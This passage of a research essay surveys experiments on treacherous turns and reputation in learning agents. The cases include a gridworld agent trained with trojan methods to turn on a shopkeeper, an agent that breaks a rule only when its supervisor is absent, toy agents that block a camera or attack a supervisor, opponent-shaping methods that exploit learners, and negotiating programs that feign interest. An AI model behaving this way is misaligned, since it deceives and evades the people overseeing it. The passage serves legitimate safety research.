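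Ashcraft and colleagues found that a more capable learner did worse. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains a neural network by repeated small changes towards higher reward. They placed Link, the crystal, the hole and the hearts at random in each episode so that he couldn't memorize a route. They also changed the rewards so that, once he had the better bow, turning against the shopkeeper always earned more reward than delivering crystals. PPO had trouble learning even to deliver crystals. When it did learn, it stopped exploring and never discovered the alternative with the higher reward.

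The firm in the ten-round example could start from constant honesty and raise its profit one round at a time. Link can't improve by small steps, because shooting the shopkeeper earns nothing unless he also reaches the machine, switches it on and collects the heart. A learner that tries only one unusual action at a time will see no benefit, so it can fail to discover a profitable defection even when nothing prevents the defection.

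The network could represent the behaviour, though. Ashcraft and colleagues got it by borrowing a method from trojan attacks, in which someone trains a hidden response to a trigger into a model. In half of the training environments, Link never had the better bow, and they rewarded him only for crystals. In the other half, he had it from the start, and they rewarded him only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They also trained a network to imitate a hand-written program. An episode counted as a success if Link never shot at the shopkeeper without the better bow but did shoot at him with it:

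| How Link learned | Never has the better bow | Has it from the start | Gets it during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan training | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Trojan training, with starts where the turn always pays more | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Imitating the program | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| The program itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the bow arrives partway through an episode, which never happened in training for the two trojan methods. The networks still usually combined the two behaviours correctly. But Ashcraft and colleagues don't count this as a real treacherous turn, because they had deliberately trained both behaviours.

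The same researchers got a similar result in a simpler environment from Google DeepMind, where an agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square but is punished if a supervisor is present. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. When he was present in a random half of the episodes, the agent learned, without error, to take the shortcut only in his absence. Like the cleaner fish that respond to a partner's line of sight, the agent needed only something it could see, in this case whether the supervisor was present.

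### Succeeding on the first attempt

Several readers of Trazzi's post objected that Link had practised. Rohin Shah wrote that the demonstration would be more persuasive if Link turned on the shopkeeper the first time. ZachWeems argued that in a real treacherous turn, the agent can predict what it will gain by misbehaving before it has tried. Trazzi agreed, and replied that such an agent would already have to know what the overseer wants and which actions he is likely to punish. If it hadn't learned this from experience, it would have to get it elsewhere, perhaps from books or Wikipedia.

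The objection matters because many imitators get only one chance. The monopolist in the chain-store game can give in only once, and people who catch an AI system trying to disable its supervisor are unlikely to let it practise. An anonymous commenter defended Trazzi by suggesting that we think of the first 1,999 episodes as taking place in Link's mind, before the real one. Link would then need no real practice, but the imagined episodes must include a shopkeeper who reacts as the real one would.

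*AI Risk Demos*, an essay on another of Armstrong's toy models, compares the two kinds of learner. An agent earns a reward for pushing a single block into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it has seen one go in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one block and then pushing in several others. A learner that only repeats what has worked found this trick after perhaps 100,000 trials. A planner that searches through a model of the game could find it without having tried it.

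The essay also says that the planner's behaviour would depend on what its model contains. In a related game, the agent can crush a human supervisor in a corner and then push in any number of blocks. If the agent's model leaves out what the supervisor does, the agent has no reason to attack and looks safe and useful. If it then acquires a better model, it may attack without warning. More computing power could have the same effect, because a planner that searches 1,000 possibilities might usually settle on the honest plan, while one that searches 10,000 finds the dishonest one.

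So first-time success does require some prior knowledge of the overseer, but this is knowledge of how the overseer responds. Trazzi's list covers what overseers want and what they punish, and the planner needs to know what ends the game. An imitator can know these things without representing the observer's prior or posterior beliefs, and some observers, such as cameras, have no beliefs to represent.

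A supervisor whose trust changes is harder to plan around, because the planner has to predict how she will respond to a record she has never seen. The planner might extrapolate from how other supervisors responded, if it has enough data about them. Without such data, it would need to work out what she would conclude from the record, and a model of her beliefs would be most useful for this. A planner's first attempt with an unfamiliar observer is therefore a better test of belief modeling than its performance after any amount of practice.

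### Players that shape how others learn

Opponents that learn are closer to the observers in reputation games, because their later actions depend on what they have seen. Researchers who study "opponent shaping" train one player to influence how another learns, mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

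Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how the two players behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected long-run payoffs. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA player instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the change the opponent will make after this round of learning if she is a naive learner, and η is her step size. Since V₂ also depends on θ₁, the LOLA player can choose his own behaviour partly for its effect on what she learns. Two naive learners end up defecting. Two LOLA players learn tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, and so they cooperate.

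LOLA is the closest thing in machine learning to a belief-based rule. It uses the opponent's current parameters, θ₂, in place of the posterior, and the opponent's learning rule in place of Bayes' rule. The basic method is given both. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates θ₂ from the opponent's actions. It learned to cooperate too, but this version still required the opponent's learning rule to be known.

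*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA treats its opponent as a naive learner even when the opponent is something else, such as another LOLA player. Two LOLA players then each act as if they can shape the other without having to adapt in return, which can lead to large losses. In the game of chicken, where two drivers lose 100 each if neither swerves, a pair of LOLA players averaged about −86.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, report that result, and they propose a method, M-FOS, that has no model of how the opponent learns. M-FOS treats a whole episode of the game as a single move in a longer game. It chooses how to play the next episode, the opponent learns from that episode in her own way, and M-FOS adjusts its choices to raise its total over 100 such moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did much better than LOLA:

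| Match | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner against naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA against naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

(Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better one. The victory over LOLA came from a genetic algorithm. With PPO, the match was about even, at roughly −1 each.)

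Against a naive learner, M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperative enough. It then alternates between defecting and a milder policy that keeps the learner cooperating on terms that favour M-FOS. M-FOS learned both this strategy and its timing from its own payoffs, without being programmed to build up cooperation and then exploit it, much as we would expect on the third view.

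But in these matrix games, M-FOS has access to the policy its opponent used in the last episode, which most imitators don't have. It is like a firm that knows what its customer currently believes but not how she updates her beliefs. These results therefore show that an imitator needn't understand how the observer learns, but they don't show that he can do without knowing her current state of mind.

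A second experiment, using the Coin Game, removes this help. Two players collect coloured coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The input to M-FOS showed only the effects of the opponent's past actions. M-FOS still averaged about 44 points against a PPO learner, which lost about 25. Two PPO learners playing each other averaged about 4. This is better evidence for the trial-and-error view, although the M-FOS network has a memory that could have held some estimate of the opponent.

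In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) gave a small language model even simpler information, the last round and a count of how often each of the four possible outcomes of a round had occurred. They trained this model, the shaper, against a second copy that updated itself after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated itself only after 100 rounds, so its training rewarded it for the long-run effects of its play on the other's learning. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 each per round, while the shaper earned 3.96 and held its opponent to 0.10.

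The shaper had only a tally of outcomes, like the sellers who could count their high and low effort instead of calculating a buyer's posterior. But when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of the interactions so far, it didn't become a shaper, because shaping also required learning on a longer timescale than the opponent. In training, the shapers reduced their cooperation more slowly if the opponent had started out inclined to defect. Garcia Segura and colleagues take this as a sign that such an opponent needed more encouragement before the shapers could exploit it.

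All these opponents are easier to exploit than a customer who uses Bayes' rule and expects a self-interested firm to cheat eventually. A naive learner never considers why the other player is cooperating. As with the learning algorithms in the section on payoffs, success against a naive learner doesn't guarantee success against someone more suspicious.

### An opponent that works out whom it is facing

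In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that come closer to a real observer. The networks played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a large variety of simple players, each with its own fixed odds of cooperating after each outcome of the last round. They weren't given the type of player they faced, but learned to infer it from the record and adapt within a single game.

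Weis and colleagues then froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it. The frozen network served as an observer because it still updated its expectations from the record, using a fixed method. The new network learned to exploit this by controlling the frozen network's input to get it to cooperate on unfair terms.

The new network used a sequence model to predict both players' actions and rewards, and it chose its moves by simulating how the game might continue. But a second training method without this simulation gave similar results. Weis and colleagues didn't build a model of the opponent's beliefs or learning into either method. The networks could still have developed one, since the theorems on agents' memory imply that a player that has to distinguish between opponents must remember something about them.

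When two networks that had learned to exploit others met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Networks trained in a mixed population of simple players and other learners also came to cooperate, but they ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them in advance whom they were facing. An opponent that already knows whom it is facing has nothing to infer from a player's behaviour, so the player has no reason to cultivate an impression. Reputation disappears from the economic models for the same reason when customers already know the firm's type.

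### Negotiators that feigned interest

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) made a well-known claim, in *Deal or No Deal?*, that machines can learn deception by themselves. They trained programs to divide up books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each side had private values for the items. In one negotiation with a person, only the two hats were worth anything to the program. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books. When the person refused, it gave up the books as well and kept the hats, scoring the maximum of 10 to the person's 6.

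Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this. They note that deceit requires hypotheses about what the other side believes, and that their programs had learned it "without any explicit human design". The second point is right in that nobody rewarded feigned interest as such. But the programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator. The best version also planned ahead by considering ten candidates for each message, simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, and choosing the one with the highest expected score.

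The simulations forecast what a partner would write, not what she would believe. Consistent with this, the programs sometimes opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the programs had learned that partners rarely argue after such an opening, because in the human data it usually came at the end of a negotiation. Someone who understood why people stop arguing at that point would not have expected this to work.

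The forecasts also failed when the partners changed, so an imitator that relies on forecasts of behaviour can do well with familiar observers and still struggle with new ones. The planning program scored nearly twice as much as the simple imitator it had practised against, 8.3 to 4.2. Against people, it won by only 4.6 to 4.2, and it reached a deal in just 57% of negotiations, compared with 77% for a program that only imitated. People often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn partner, and practising against the simulated partner hadn't prepared the program for that.

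### Language models and the last round

Unlike Link, large language models can often defect at a sensible time in a game they have never practised. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and more than 7,000 ten-round games. Some models cooperated until the last round and then defected. Others mostly cooperated even when their partner could no longer punish them, and a third group defected from the start. In their written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 models frequently used the words "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10.

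These words are suggestive, but the behaviour requires only knowing how much of the game remains. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a slightly more gradual pattern that also depends only on the time remaining. An agent began to take advantage of its partner in round 9 and played its exact best response in the last round.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But in games with a known last round, it cooperated no less in that round than in earlier ones. It seemed to associate a fixed end with less cooperation in general, without working backwards from the final round. The smaller models' cooperation didn't depend on whether the game had a fixed end.

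A model's written explanation can also include the right consideration without that consideration guiding its choice. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model's explanation included the 75% chance that the game would end after any round, but the model still cooperated, on the stated grounds that this might "foster trust" if the game continued. A reputation had little value in a game likely to end so soon. The word "trust" in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't prove that an estimate of the partner's trust determined its choice.

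Experimenters who want to test a model's timing also have to tell it when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version on this point. Its models cooperated in about 90% of rounds throughout a 15-round game, but they had not been told its length, so continuing to cooperate could have been sensible. The first version had compared their play with the backward-induction prediction that they should always defect.

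Models respond to whether anyone will hear about their behaviour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested whether they would help a stranger who couldn't repay them. Without gossip, most models consistently refused in games with a fixed end, and the reasoning models refused in games without one. When everyone could read gossip about past behaviour and the game had no fixed end, every model helped at least some of the time. As with the children who shared more when another child was watching, this could reflect either an expectation about what others will think or a learned habit.

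Repeated play could help separate planning from learning by experience. *SODE* (2026) records the round in which each agent first defects, over a series of games in a group of five, and tests whether that round comes earlier in later games, as it does among people. Agents see totals of past cooperation and defection but not which partner did what. If the timing is right from the first game, the agents can't have learned it during the experiment.

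It could still have come from the training data. Language models are trained on a great deal of human text, which describes people's motives and explains why a rational player defects in the last round. Trazzi mentioned this source of knowledge when he suggested that an agent might learn about overseers from books. A language model that times its first defection well therefore doesn't show what a system without a human model would do, and neither does the shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues, which started as a language model.

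M-FOS and the networks of Weis and colleagues are better candidates, because they learned from games rather than human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that an AI system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. A researcher could train such a system against a supervisor who uses Bayes' rule, varying the supervisor's prior between episodes and hiding her posterior from the learner. If the learner came to defect at about the right time, the researcher could search its network for a quantity that rises and falls with the supervisor's posterior, and check whether changing that quantity changes the timing of the learner's defection.
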